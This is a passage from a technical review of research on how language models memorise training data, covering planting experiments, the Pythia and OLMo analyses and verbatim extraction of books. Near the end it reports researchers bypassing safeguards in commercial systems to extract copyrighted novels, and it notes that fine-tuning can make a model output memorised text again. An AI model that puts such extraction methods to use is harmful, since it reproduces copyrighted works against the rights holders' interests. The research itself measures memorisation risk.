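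But prediction 4 allowed for one exception, in which ordinary prose can displace a passage by making finer general knowledge worth storing. The formula of Gu and colleagues predicts the size of this effect. The threshold is a share of the data, so a corpus five times as large requires five times as many copies of a passage. Passages only slightly above the threshold in the smaller corpus would drop below it in the larger one.

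This may also explain why different kinds of added text have different effects. When Allen-Zhu and Li diluted their biographies with facts about millions of other people, longer training recovered most of the loss. Those facts recurred too rarely to be worth storing, so they could slow learning but would take up little of the model's capacity. Gu and colleagues used web text, which is full of patterns worth storing, and longer training barely helped. The two studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

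Forgetting could also explain dilution. Training took 48,000 weight updates on the smaller Hubble corpus and 238,500 on the larger one, so an item with 256 copies came up about once every 190 updates in the first case and once every 930 in the second. With the larger corpus, the model therefore had about five times as long to forget each copy before it saw the next.

Wei and colleagues trained another six models with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, and planted the same items in only one half or one quarter of the run. The corpus and the number of copies stayed the same, so an encoder that used only counts would have kept the same passages each time. But when all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised the items, and earlier checkpoints showed the memory fading after exposure stopped. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model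 memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

That is clear evidence against prediction 6. It is more striking because the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights, fell from about a quarter of its peak to a tenth of its peak during the last quarter of training. Late copies therefore changed the weights less, but less text came after them to overwrite the result. A change in timing alone can erase a memory, so competition for space may not explain why the model remembered the passages less well when trained on the larger corpus.

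### Practice at memorising

When a passage appears in training can affect how much of it a model memorises, even before any forgetting takes place. Huang, Yang and Potts planted the same passages in Pythia models at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps into their original training. With the same number of appearances, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches, partly because a better language model has fewer residual bits to store. But later checkpoints also memorised more when the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens into a random order, which makes knowledge of English much less useful.

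Nguyen and colleagues removed the help from language altogether. As the previous section described, their models trained on random strings of 100 bits, where the k-th most common string had a frequency proportional to 1/k, and memorised them roughly in order of frequency. An encoder with a fixed method of storage would need the same number of appearances for every string. Instead, the rarer strings, which the models memorised later in training, needed fewer:

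appearances needed ∝ k^(−a), where a is about 0.7 for twelve-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models

At an exponent of 0.7, a string that was ten times rarer needed a fifth as many appearances, but it appeared a tenth as often, so reaching that number took about twice as long.

From this, Nguyen and colleagues worked out how fast the models were improving. Suppose the number of bits stored at each appearance grows with training time t as t^b. The total stored about string k by time t is then proportional to t^(b+1)/k. The model has memorised the string once this total reaches a fixed number of bits, so t^(b+1) must be proportional to k at that moment. The time taken is the number of appearances divided by the string's frequency, which is proportional to k^(1−a). Combining the two gives

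b = a / (1 − a)

or about 2.3 for twelve-layer models and 5.7 for one-layer models. In a twelve-layer model, doubling the training time multiplied the number of bits stored per appearance by about five. Larger models kept improving for longer before the trend stopped.

The switch to new strings halfway through training, described in the previous section, tested whether practice was the cause. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single appearance.

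This contradicts prediction 6, even though the strings share no structure and knowing the first set doesn't help the model guess any bit of the second. The model can still reuse its method of storing and finding strings. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attention layers learned to turn the opening of any string, including one they had never processed, into a distinctive internal code. The feed-forward layers could then attach the rest of the string to that code. When the researchers replaced the final model's feed-forward layers with those saved before the switch, the model regained some of its recall of the old strings.

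The calculation in the second section leaves this out because an optimal encoder has the best method from the start. A real model has to learn one during training, so it stores late passages more efficiently than early ones. It also has less time to forget the late passages.

Memorising a random string after one appearance takes less information than memorising a page of text. A string counted as memorised at 90% accuracy, which can take as few as 53 bits. At 3 bits a token, 53 bits can store about 18 tokens of prose, not far from the 12 that Pythia could reproduce after one appearance.

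### Predictable text and fine-tuning

In the experiments with Pythia, ordinary passages were easier to memorise than shuffled ones in every comparison but one. After a single appearance, models could reproduce only about 5 shuffled tokens in a row. Yet the shuffled passages that models did memorise became predictable faster during training than the ordinary ones. Prediction 3 describes this difference between log loss and exact copies. A model can store more bits about a shuffled passage and still be further from reproducing it, because the passage starts with many more residual bits.

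Huang, Yang and Potts also found that a model doesn't need to recall every token of a memorised passage. They replaced part of the model's internal activations for the prompt with activations from unrelated text. Some of the following tokens changed, showing that they depended on that part of the prompt. Others stayed the same, apparently because the model could predict them from the words just before them. This fits the idea of residual bits.

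If memorisation depends on residual bits and repetition, it should be predictable in advance. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) predicted it for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a million sequences from each of six sources, including web pages, books, code and emails. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly after fine-tuning but not before. They then trained a classifier to identify these sequences using only measurements from the original model.

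For Pythia, the classifier ranked a memorised sequence above one that was not memorised between 90% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the source. Memorised sequences tended to have a low loss before fine-tuning, or a loss that dropped quickly after one training step. How well an ordinary program could compress a sequence was a much weaker predictor. This fits the idea of residual bits, since they measure the information that this particular model lacks, and a general-purpose compressor does not measure that.

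Repetition still mattered among sequences that were equally easy to learn. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with others that had nearly the same initial loss and the same drop in loss after one step. They counted how often eight-token phrases from each sequence recurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In a collection of mathematical web pages, the median count among quickly learned sequences was about 4,700 for memorised ones and 35 for the rest. They had already removed near-identical sequences from the comparison, so much of the repetition came from shared pieces of text, as in the near-copy experiments.

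A comparison of model sizes supports another part of prediction 2, that a larger model should keep what a smaller one keeps and add more. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. The largest model memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest memorised. Each doubling in size raised the memorisation rate by 31% to 78%, depending on the source.

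Their last experiment suggests that, after a single pass through the data, memorisation was limited by how much the model could learn from each appearance of a sequence, rather than by competition between sequences for space. They removed the sequences that the classifier ranked highest and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model again. If space had been the limit, the model should have memorised other sequences in their place. But on web pages, removing the top 1% reduced the memorisation rate from 0.039% to zero, and on code, removing the top 10% reduced it from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Tan and colleagues reached a similar result with hidden numbers, which their adapter stored only in part even though it had ample room.

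## Evidence from models whose training data are public

Planting experiments isolate the effect of repetition, but planted passages are a tiny, hand-picked part of the training data. The developers of a few open models publish all the text they trained on, so researchers can take an ordinary passage, check whether the model reproduces it and look up how often it appeared. They can then test on natural text whether models keep the most repeated passages first (prediction 2) and whether the effect of surprise depends on the distortion measure (prediction 3). However, heavily repeated text also tends to be predictable, so the effects of repetition and surprise are hard to separate.

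### Model size, copies and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization*, the paper that defined discoverable extraction, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family of open models. The share of sequences they could extract grew roughly with the logarithm of three quantities: the number of parameters, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each time one of these doubled, the share rose by about the same amount.

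Prediction 2 can account for the relation with model size. Suppose again that the number of passages appearing at least n times is A/n, for some constant A. About A/n² passages then appear exactly n times, and together they supply A/n appearances. If a model keeps every passage with at least T copies, the amount of training text it can reproduce is

sum of A/n from n = T to n = N ≈ A ln(N/T)

where N is the highest count in the data. Doubling the storage budget halves T, which adds A ln 2 however large the model already is. A repetition threshold therefore gives a straight line against the logarithm of model size, provided that the counts follow this distribution.

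The relation between extraction and the number of copies fits the theory less well, since a single threshold would make extraction jump at one count. Extraction instead rises gradually, as in the planting experiments with books, which suggests that thresholds vary or that passages are partly stored. Prompt length doesn't affect the allocation, because a prompt doesn't change what the weights hold, but a longer prompt provides more text for identifying the passage.

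Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, repeated the test on 20 models from six families. They took up to 300,000 sequences from each source in a model's training data, prompted the model with 32 tokens from each sequence and required the next 32 to match exactly. Larger models memorised more in every family, but rates differed between families by up to a hundredfold. StarCoder, trained only on program code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and the first generation of OLMo had the lowest. For the largest Pythia model, the rate works out at about 0.2%.

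The counts for Pythia show where the growth flattens:

| Parameters | Sequences memorised | From GitHub code | From web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2,278 | 2,082 | 51 |
| 410 million | 5,860 | 4,995 | 411 |
| 1 billion | 8,368 | 6,929 | 815 |
| 2.8 billion | 9,147 | 7,575 | 805 |
| 6.9 billion | 10,531 | 8,350 | 1,376 |
| 12 billion | 10,647 | 8,380 | 1,427 |

The gain per doubling in model size fell from about 2,600 sequences between the two smallest models to about 150 between the two largest. In OLMo 2, by contrast, the gain per doubling was largest at the top of the range, and the count rose from 39,219 sequences at 1 billion parameters to 96,284 at 32 billion.

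Pythia still had text left to memorise, since it failed to reproduce 99.8% of the sample. Under the formula above, a plateau can occur if few passages have counts just below the current threshold, because lowering the threshold then adds little text. The plateau could also mean that the larger models had enough capacity but too few exposures to learn more, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Borkar and colleagues. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

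The mix of memorised text also changed with model size. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, memorised code grew fourfold and memorised web text grew 28-fold. This is roughly what prediction 2 implies if code contains more copied material, because a small model would use its capacity on that material first. But code is also more predictable than prose, and Chen and colleagues did not compare their results with matched unseen text. Part of StarCoder's high rate may therefore come from code that any good model could complete without having memorised it.

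In a direct search for a frequency threshold, larger models in a family memorised sequences with lower average token frequencies. This average measures how common a sequence's tokens are, but a sequence of common words may have appeared only once. The averages for memorised and unmemorised sequences also overlapped heavily, so they did not determine which sequences a model kept.

### Entropy and closeness to the original

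Prediction 3 says that exact copying should favour predictable text. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, report a strikingly regular relation of this kind in OLMo, OpenLLaMA and Pythia models. Their method takes a large random sample of 150-token sequences from the training data, 300,000 of them for OLMo 2 7B, and has four steps:

1. Give the model the first 100 tokens of each sequence and let it generate 50 more.
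2. Find the edit distance between the output and the true continuation, counted in tokens changed, added or dropped. A perfect copy has a distance of 0, and the maximum is 50.
3. Pool all the true continuations that have the same distance.
4. Count how often each token occurs in each pool, and calculate the pool's entropy from those frequencies.

If pₑ(x) is the share of token x in the pool for distance e, the entropy is

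H(e) = − sum over tokens x of pₑ(x) log₂ pₑ(x)

For OLMo 2 7B, the fitted line rises from 3.7 bits at distance 0 to about 10.8 bits at distance 50, and the correlation between entropy and distance is 0.945. The correlation is 0.972 for OLMo 1B and above 0.9 for most of the other models. OpenLLaMA 7B has the lowest, at 0.814. For single sequences, the correlation is only about 0.6. Compressing each pool with zlib gives no useful relation, with a correlation of −0.264 for OLMo 2 7B.

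The jump from 0.6 to above 0.9 occurs because pooling replaces hundreds of thousands of scattered points with 51 averages, which lie closer to a line. It does not mean that pooling predicts memorisation better. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can't predict the outcome for an individual sequence.

Pooling also changes what the entropy measures. A pool of 1,000 copies of a licence notice with 50 tokens, all different, has an entropy of log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. A pool of 1,000 passages that each have 50 different tokens and share none has an entropy of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Each passage on its own has an entropy of 5.6 bits in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from variety between passages. A low entropy at distance 0 could therefore mean that the same boilerplate appeared repeatedly in the sample, which would reveal little about surprise.

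The vocabulary of the pools supports this objection. The perfect copies from OLMo 2 7B contained only about 1,000 different tokens, and the number grew exponentially with distance. When Huang and colleagues divided each pool's entropy by the highest value possible for its vocabulary, the relation between entropy and distance reversed, with a correlation of −0.906. Tokens were therefore more evenly distributed within the memorised pools. The original upward line comes from the growing range of vocabulary rather than from unpredictability within it.

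To test whether the relation depends on memory, Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure on LiveBench, a set of test questions published after OLMo 2's training, and found a correlation of 0.965. In one example, the prompt contained a table of zeros, and the model continued with more zeros. The relation therefore mostly describes how hard text is to predict, whether or not the model has trained on it.

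The line for LiveBench did start lower, at 2.2 bits instead of 3.7. Memorization could explain some of that gap, because a model can closely reproduce more varied text if it has trained on it, but LiveBench is also a different kind of text. Huang and colleagues tried to use the starting point to identify training data in general. They tested it on three collections, each split at random into text that Pythia had and had not trained on, and the starting point separated the two halves in only one collection.

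The correlation was still between 0.75 and 0.91 within each of 16 topic groups, which ranged from religious texts to software settings, so a simple contrast between code and prose can't explain it. But grouping by topic doesn't remove repeated passages.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for prediction 3 in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They measured repetition and compressibility separately, by counting how often each passage recurred in training and compressing each passage on its own with zlib. Models reproduced passages that compressed well more closely, and after fewer repeats. This is consistent with zlib's failure on pools, because Huang and colleagues also found a moderate relation when they compressed sequences one at a time.

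### Rare words and the two distortion measures

These results seem to conflict with Morris and colleagues' finding that models memorise the most bits about texts with rare words. Much of the conflict comes from measuring memorisation in different units, since a model can store more bits about a surprising passage than about a predictable one and still be further from reproducing it.

The findings are therefore compatible because they use different distortion measures, but neither tests prediction 3's claim about log loss. Testing it would require measuring the share of each passage's residual bits that the model stores, and neither a total in bits nor an edit distance gives that share.

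Units also cannot explain why a model stored a Japanese text completely, and reproduced it from a single token, even though the text was surprising. This case suggests that how easily a model can recognise a passage matters separately from how many bits the passage contains.

### How easily a model can recognise a passage

In his Delft master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) argues that the speed of memorisation depends mainly on how hard it is to tell from the prompt which sequence comes next, rather than on how much information the sequence contains. He trained small transformers, with 6 million and 24 million parameters, on sets of sequences until they could reproduce every ending.

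One experiment mixed 250 extracts from Wikipedia with 250 random sequences. The model memorised the Wikipedia text first when the random tokens came from a vocabulary of 10, but it memorised the random sequences first when the vocabulary was 10,000, even though each random token then carried 13.3 bits. A rule based only on the amount of information would predict the opposite.

Álvarez Lucendo ran a more controlled experiment that kept the amount of information fixed, using five sets of 2,000 sequences, each with a random prompt of exactly 240 bits and a random ending of 350 bits. The sets differed only in the form of the prompt, which ranged from 120 tokens with 4 possible values each to 24 tokens with 1,024 possible values each. The models learned the endings faster when the prompts had fewer but more distinctive tokens. With 4 values, about 500 of the 2,000 sequences have the same token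 at a given position, so the model has to combine many positions to identify one sequence. With 1,024 values, only about two sequences do, so one or two positions are enough.

The endings in all five sets take the same number of bits to store, 700,000 in total. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this is about 3% of the smaller model's capacity. The experiment therefore measures how fast a model learns when it has capacity to spare, while the calculation in the second section concerns what a model keeps when capacity is short. Learning speed also affects what a model keeps in real training, because a passage appears a limited number of times. If a model learns a distinctive passage in fewer appearances, that passage has a lower repetition threshold.

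Álvarez Lucendo also varied the rule that linked prompts to endings. In the easiest version, each new token depended only on the previous token and the position. In harder versions, it also depended on a token from the prompt, taken either from a fixed place or from a place that kept changing. Models learned the easier rules faster, but those rules also contained less information. With 100 possible tokens and 50 positions, the easiest rule has at most 5,000 entries, or about 33,000 bits, for the whole set of 6,000 sequences. The harder rules have up to 500,000 entries. The experiment therefore can't show whether models learned the harder rules more slowly because recognition was harder or because there was more to store.

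The explanation is weakest for ordinary language. Álvarez Lucendo inserted unique identifying tokens into natural text, translated the prompts, and gave paraphrased prompts the same ending. None of these changes had a detectable effect on memorisation. He suggests that ordinary prompts already contain so many clues that adding or removing one makes no difference.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

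Large-scale data from Pythia give the idea more support. Pythia's developers and their collaborators published a list of every 32-token continuation that each Pythia model reproduces from the preceding 32 tokens. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided these sequences into three classes and trained a separate statistical model for each class to predict which sequences Pythia would memorise.

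| Class | Definition | What makes memorisation more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | At least 6 copies in the training data | Predictable continuation, unpredictable prompt |
| Reconstructed | A pattern that repeats or counts upwards | Predictable continuation |
| Recollected | Everything else | Predictable continuation, unpredictable prompt, no rare tokens, more copies |

Surprise thus had opposite effects in the prompt and the continuation. An unpredictable continuation has more residual bits, so it takes more storage to reproduce exactly. The model doesn't have to reproduce the prompt, because the user supplies it, and an unpredictable prompt often occurs before only one continuation. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that such a prompt works like a unique index entry. This fits Álvarez Lucendo's account of recognition, though the evidence here is a correlation in existing data rather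 than an experiment.

A difference in which text was scored helps explain the conflicting results on rare words. Rare tokens in the continuation made exact recall of recollected text less likely, as prediction 3 implies for exact copies. Morris and colleagues scored whole texts, in which a rare word near the start can help the model recognise the rest.

Most of the memorised text in every model was recited. The recollected share rose from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model, while the reconstructed share barely changed. This is the pattern to expect if models store heavily copied text first and rarer text as their capacity grows. Reconstruction needs only a general rule, which even the smallest model had room for.

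The effect of additional copies is harder to reconcile with the theory. More copies made memorisation more likely among recollection candidates, which had up to five copies, but the number hardly mattered among sequences with six or more. Six is not a true repetition threshold, since the model fails to reproduce many sequences with more than five copies. Prashanth and colleagues chose it because the model's loss best distinguished memorised sequences from the rest at that count. Their statistical model assumes that each extra copy has the same effect, and a few sequences have enormous counts, so it could miss the kind of logarithmic growth that Carlini and colleagues found.

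Memorization was also hardest to predict for recollected text. The classifier for this category produced many false positives, so the number of copies, token rarity and predictability leave much unexplained about why models keep some rare passages and lose others.

### How recited and recollected text develop during training

Pythia's developers also saved copies of the models throughout training, so researchers can trace how a model comes to memorize a sequence. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences with two control groups of the same size. The control sequences appeared in the training data a similar number of times, but the finished model could not reproduce them.

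In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the figure for the controls. Many of these sequences could be extracted exactly only later, as expected if storage builds up gradually and a single wrong token makes a copy inexact.

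To find out what maintained these memories, Eichin and colleagues simulated single training steps at the saved checkpoints. They added a sequence to a batch of other text and split the resulting change in the weights into three parts. These came from the sequence itself, the other text, and weight decay, a form of regularisation that steadily shrinks the weights. For each part they measured alignment, which has a maximum of 1 and is positive if the change lowers the loss on the sequence and negative if it raises the loss.

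A sequence's own contribution had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for the controls, so memorised sequences gained more from each appearance. The other training text had a negative alignment with recited sequences from around step 256, and this became more negative until the end of training. For recollected sequences it stayed near zero. This suggests that other text keeps overwriting recited passages and the model relearns them from their many copies, while recollected passages need few copies because other training has little effect on them.

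In Eichin and colleagues' account, a passage's threshold depends on how much the model's memory of it overlaps with what the model learns from the rest of the data. A model can retain a rare passage if it happens to be stored in weights that other text seldom changes. This mechanism differs from competition for a fixed budget, in which every bit of storage is interchangeable.

The comparison is biased because recollected sequences are by definition the rare ones that survived, so other text would be expected to do them little harm. The unmemorised controls also had alignments near zero, so a lack of interference can't explain why some sequences are kept and others are lost. The sequence's own contribution distinguishes the two groups better. The samples are small, and the simulated steps leave out momentum, the part of each real update that carries over from earlier batches.

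When Eichin and colleagues repeated the test on sequences drawn from the published list, Pythia failed to reproduce between 10% and 20% of them exactly. They attribute this to small numerical differences in hardware and software, since only a few tokens changed. A passage that is only just extractable can therefore count as memorised on one machine and not on another, which bears on all the counts from Pythia.

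### Passages that appear only once

Duan and colleagues describe the hardest cases for a repetition threshold, which are complex passages that appeared once, early in training, and that the model could still reproduce much later. They studied Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, both trained on public data, using passages that zlib could shrink by no more than 20%. They excluded any passage that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example. At a series of checkpoints, they gave the model 32 tokens from each passage and measured the edit distance between its output and the next 64 tokens of the passage.

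The average distance from the original showed no trend across checkpoints in either model, though it should have grown if later training had gradually erased the memories. The distance for individual passages rose and fell about equally often. For some passages, it fell from above 50 at step 10,000 to below 10 within the next 10,000 steps, although the search found no new exposure to them. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

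Adding a small amount of random noise to every weight recovered many latent passages without any further training. This was repeated 200 times, and the output closest to the true text was kept. The method did not recover passages that the model had failed to memorise or had not yet trained on. Choosing the best of 200 outputs supplies at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, so the noise can't have produced 64 tokens of complex text by luck, and the information must already have been in the weights.

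Partial storage explains most of this, since a slight change in the weights can reverse a close ranking between two tokens. The latent passages also had a much lower loss than unmemorised ones, so the model stored much of their information throughout. Drawing 200 random samples from the unchanged model did not reliably recover them. This is consistent with the model missing more than about 8 bits of each passage, because 200 attempts would then usually fail.

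Under the allocation rule, a single exposure should not leave that much behind, because passages that appear once are among the last that a model with 1 billion parameters would store. The obvious explanation is that the search missed near-copies of these passages in the training data. If a text recurs with one word changed in every 20, the two versions share no run of 30 tokens, so Duan and colleagues' filter would treat the text as unique. But in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, near-copies with so few changes kept most of the effect of exact copies.

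The published examples support the reply. One is an automatic message in an Ubuntu chat room that directs Spanish speakers to a Spanish channel. Another is a blog's disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. Many pages share this kind of standard wording with small variations. At later checkpoints, the model's version of the chat message included a command for joining the channel that wasn't in the tested passage. The model had probably learned the command from other versions of the message. Such variants would also explain why the memories didn't fade, since each new one would refresh them. In the Hubble experiment, by contrast, memories of planted passages faded once copies stopped appearing in the training data.

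Much of the recollected text that Prashanth and colleagues found was legal or religious, which also suggests hidden variants. But when they counted similar sequences with nearly the same prompt, recollection candidates with more of them were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less likely. They suggest that the model had learned the small differences between versions, such as two translations of the same verse. This doesn't rule out that near-copies help memorisation. Variants that continue differently can strengthen memorisation of the shared wording and still make an exact match less likely, because the model may produce the wrong version.

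Planted passages provide a cleaner test because researchers can make sure the training data contain no near-copies of them. In the experiments with Hubble and Pythia, a single copy of a passage led to little memorization. Near-copies are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the complex passages that Duan and colleagues found. A search that allowed scattered changes, instead of requiring 30 identical tokens in a row, would show how many of those passages have no near-copies.

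## Extracting books from open and commercial models

An average rate of memorisation can hide a few works that a model keeps almost whole. Most sentences in a novel appear once in each copy, so under prediction 2 most of the book should cross the repetition threshold at about the same number of copies. If a book is below the threshold, prediction 5 implies that the model should keep only what the book shares with other text. Researchers can test these predictions by working through whole books instead of sampling random passages. But they usually can't count the copies, because the developers of the models that memorise the most have not published their training data.

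### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books in the 2025 study that set the 0.1% cut-off for probabilistic extraction. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles used to train the Llama and Pythia models. They drew 100 titles at random and picked the rest to include famous works, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama.

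The researchers slide a 100-token window along each book, 10 characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they prompt the model with the first 50 tokens and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation with a probability of 0.1% or more.

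Llama 3.1 70B has an extraction rate of about 0.6% on random passages from Books3. Its coverage of the 200 books varies widely, from less than 2% for nearly two thirds of them to more than 50% for 15.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *On Liberty* | 23.1% | 73.1% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
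| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 56.9% | 72.6% | 84.2% | 27.3% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *Twilight* | 0.0% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Models reproduce only small amounts of books like the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, mostly copyright notices, publishers' addresses, lists of page numbers and famous quotations. This fits prediction 5, because all of these recur in many other places. Given the opening paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B continued with new prose that correctly named the hero and another character.

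Predictable prose can't explain the high figures. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation in one of these books, a novel, had more than a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being generated, even with 800-token prompts.

Longer prompts revealed more of some older books. For *Beloved*, coverage rose from 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights therefore stored much of the novel that short prompts failed to extract, which fits the earlier evidence that recognising a passage is a separate problem from storing it. However, coverage of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* stayed low at every prompt length.

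High coverage doesn't mean that a user could generate the whole book, because each continuation needs its own 50-token prompt from the real text. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is an exception. Given the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book by continuing from its own output, with little outside help beyond chapter headings.

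### Fame and the number of copies

Cooper and colleagues found the most memorisation in very popular books, and they think parts of these books probably recur across the web. Popularity explains the extremes reasonably well. The 15 books above 50% include four Harry Potter novels, *The Hobbit* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and none of the obscure titles comes close to that level.

Coverage doesn't always follow popularity. *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey* are among the best-selling novels of this century, yet Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of each is below 6%. Its coverage of *Murder on the Orient Express* is only 2.5%. Coverage is 76% for *Ulysses* and 91% for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, though both surely have fewer readers.

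Copyright status explains these cases better. Copyright in *Ulysses* and *On Liberty* has expired in the United States, so anyone there may post the full text. A recent bestseller may inspire thousands of reviews and summaries, but these repeat its plot and characters rather than its wording. Under the allocation rule, they help the model keep the gist but do little to help it keep the exact sentences.

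Results for the older Llama 1 65B support the same conclusion. It covers more than half of only five books: *The Great Gatsby*, *On Liberty*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Frankenstein*. All but *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are out of copyright in the United States, and that book is out of copyright in many other countries. Llama 3.1 70B covers more of each of the five and more than half of ten others, as expected from prediction 2 if the newer model has a lower threshold.

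*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* is famous and free to copy, yet its coverage is only 49%. Coverage was 43% in the first of four generations of large Llama models and has barely changed since. It may be low because the Books3 file contains material besides the story. This is true of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: Llama 3.1 70B has memorised the entire novel, but coverage is only 81% because the file includes a foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorised.

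Three details provide more direct evidence that copies outside Books3 matter:

- The seven largest models that may have trained on such books all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain quotations that circulate widely online.
- In one place, Llama's copy of *Harry Potter* departs from the Books3 file and matches editions printed before 2004, so the training data probably contained the older wording too.
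- Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about the first two thirds of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", starting from its first line. Coverage of the book that contains it is only 14%, but *The Atlantic* had published the essay online years earlier.

Copies on the web are probably only part of the explanation. Coverage of *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% in Llama 1 65B to 10.1% in Llama 2 70B and 65.7% in Llama 3 70B. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly ten times as much text as Llama 1, so the novel should have made up a smaller share of the training data if the number of copies had stayed the same. Either the number of copies grew even faster than the rest of the data, or Meta changed something else about the training. Cooper and colleagues think a modest number of duplicates is unlikely to fully explain the jump in Llama 3. General skill at predicting text doesn't explain it either, since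 Qwen 2.5 72B has a lower average loss than Llama 3.1 70B but memorised less.

### What exact matching misses

All these coverage figures require an exact copy of 50 tokens, so they miss near-verbatim copies. In the *Great Gatsby* example from the near-verbatim study introduced in the first section, the model's most probable continuation differed from the original only in its last punctuation mark. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, but Cooper and colleagues found that all continuations within five edits of it had a total probability of at least 71.6%.

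The model was missing 2.8 bits needed to produce the exact text, but at most 0.5 bits needed to produce a version within five edits of it. At least 2.3 of the missing bits therefore served to distinguish the exact text from nearly identical versions, and most readers would hardly notice the differences.

Across all of *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits gave 240 extractable sequences for Llama 2 7B and 4,324 for Llama 2 70B. Exact matching missed 76 (32%) of the 7B model's sequences and 1,606 (37%) of the 70B model's. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, it missed about 45%.

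Many of the missed passages were easy to extract in a slightly different form. Of the 1,606 missed passages for Llama 2 70B, 1,289 had a probability of zero for the exact text. The sampling method chooses among only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a single token outside that group can rule out the exact text. In one case, the near-copy differed from the original by a space after a dash and had a probability of 77.7%.

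Exact match is therefore a poor distortion measure for deciding whether a model has kept a book's wording, because a misplaced space counts as much as a lost paragraph. It may especially understate how much the model has kept of heavily copied works. If the training data contain several editions, a model that minimises log loss should divide its probability among their spellings and punctuation, so no single version can be close to certain even if the weights hold the whole text.

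In the *Gatsby* results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the exact text accounted for 27.5% of the near-verbatim probability of a typical extractable passage. Among passages that became extractable only at 70 billion parameters, it accounted for 12.9%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the book's multiple editions may be one reason for this difference. On Wikipedia, the exact share was very low at every model size and rose slightly with size, so editions can't be the only cause.

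### Commercial systems

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers tune them to hold conversations, add safeguards against copying and usually hide the token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract 13 books from four such systems in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied a short piece from the beginning of each book and measured how much of the rest came back. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

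| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 before they could extract any text. They also used different settings for each system and mostly reported the most successful run, so the table doesn't rank the systems by risk or by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's figure mainly reflects its refusal to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers could recover other text when they restarted from later chapters.

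A model that refuses to output memorised text still has that text in its weights. Fine-tuning can sometimes make the model output it again, and *Memorization* (2025) uses fine-tuning to look for whole books in a version of Llama 3.1 tuned to follow instructions.

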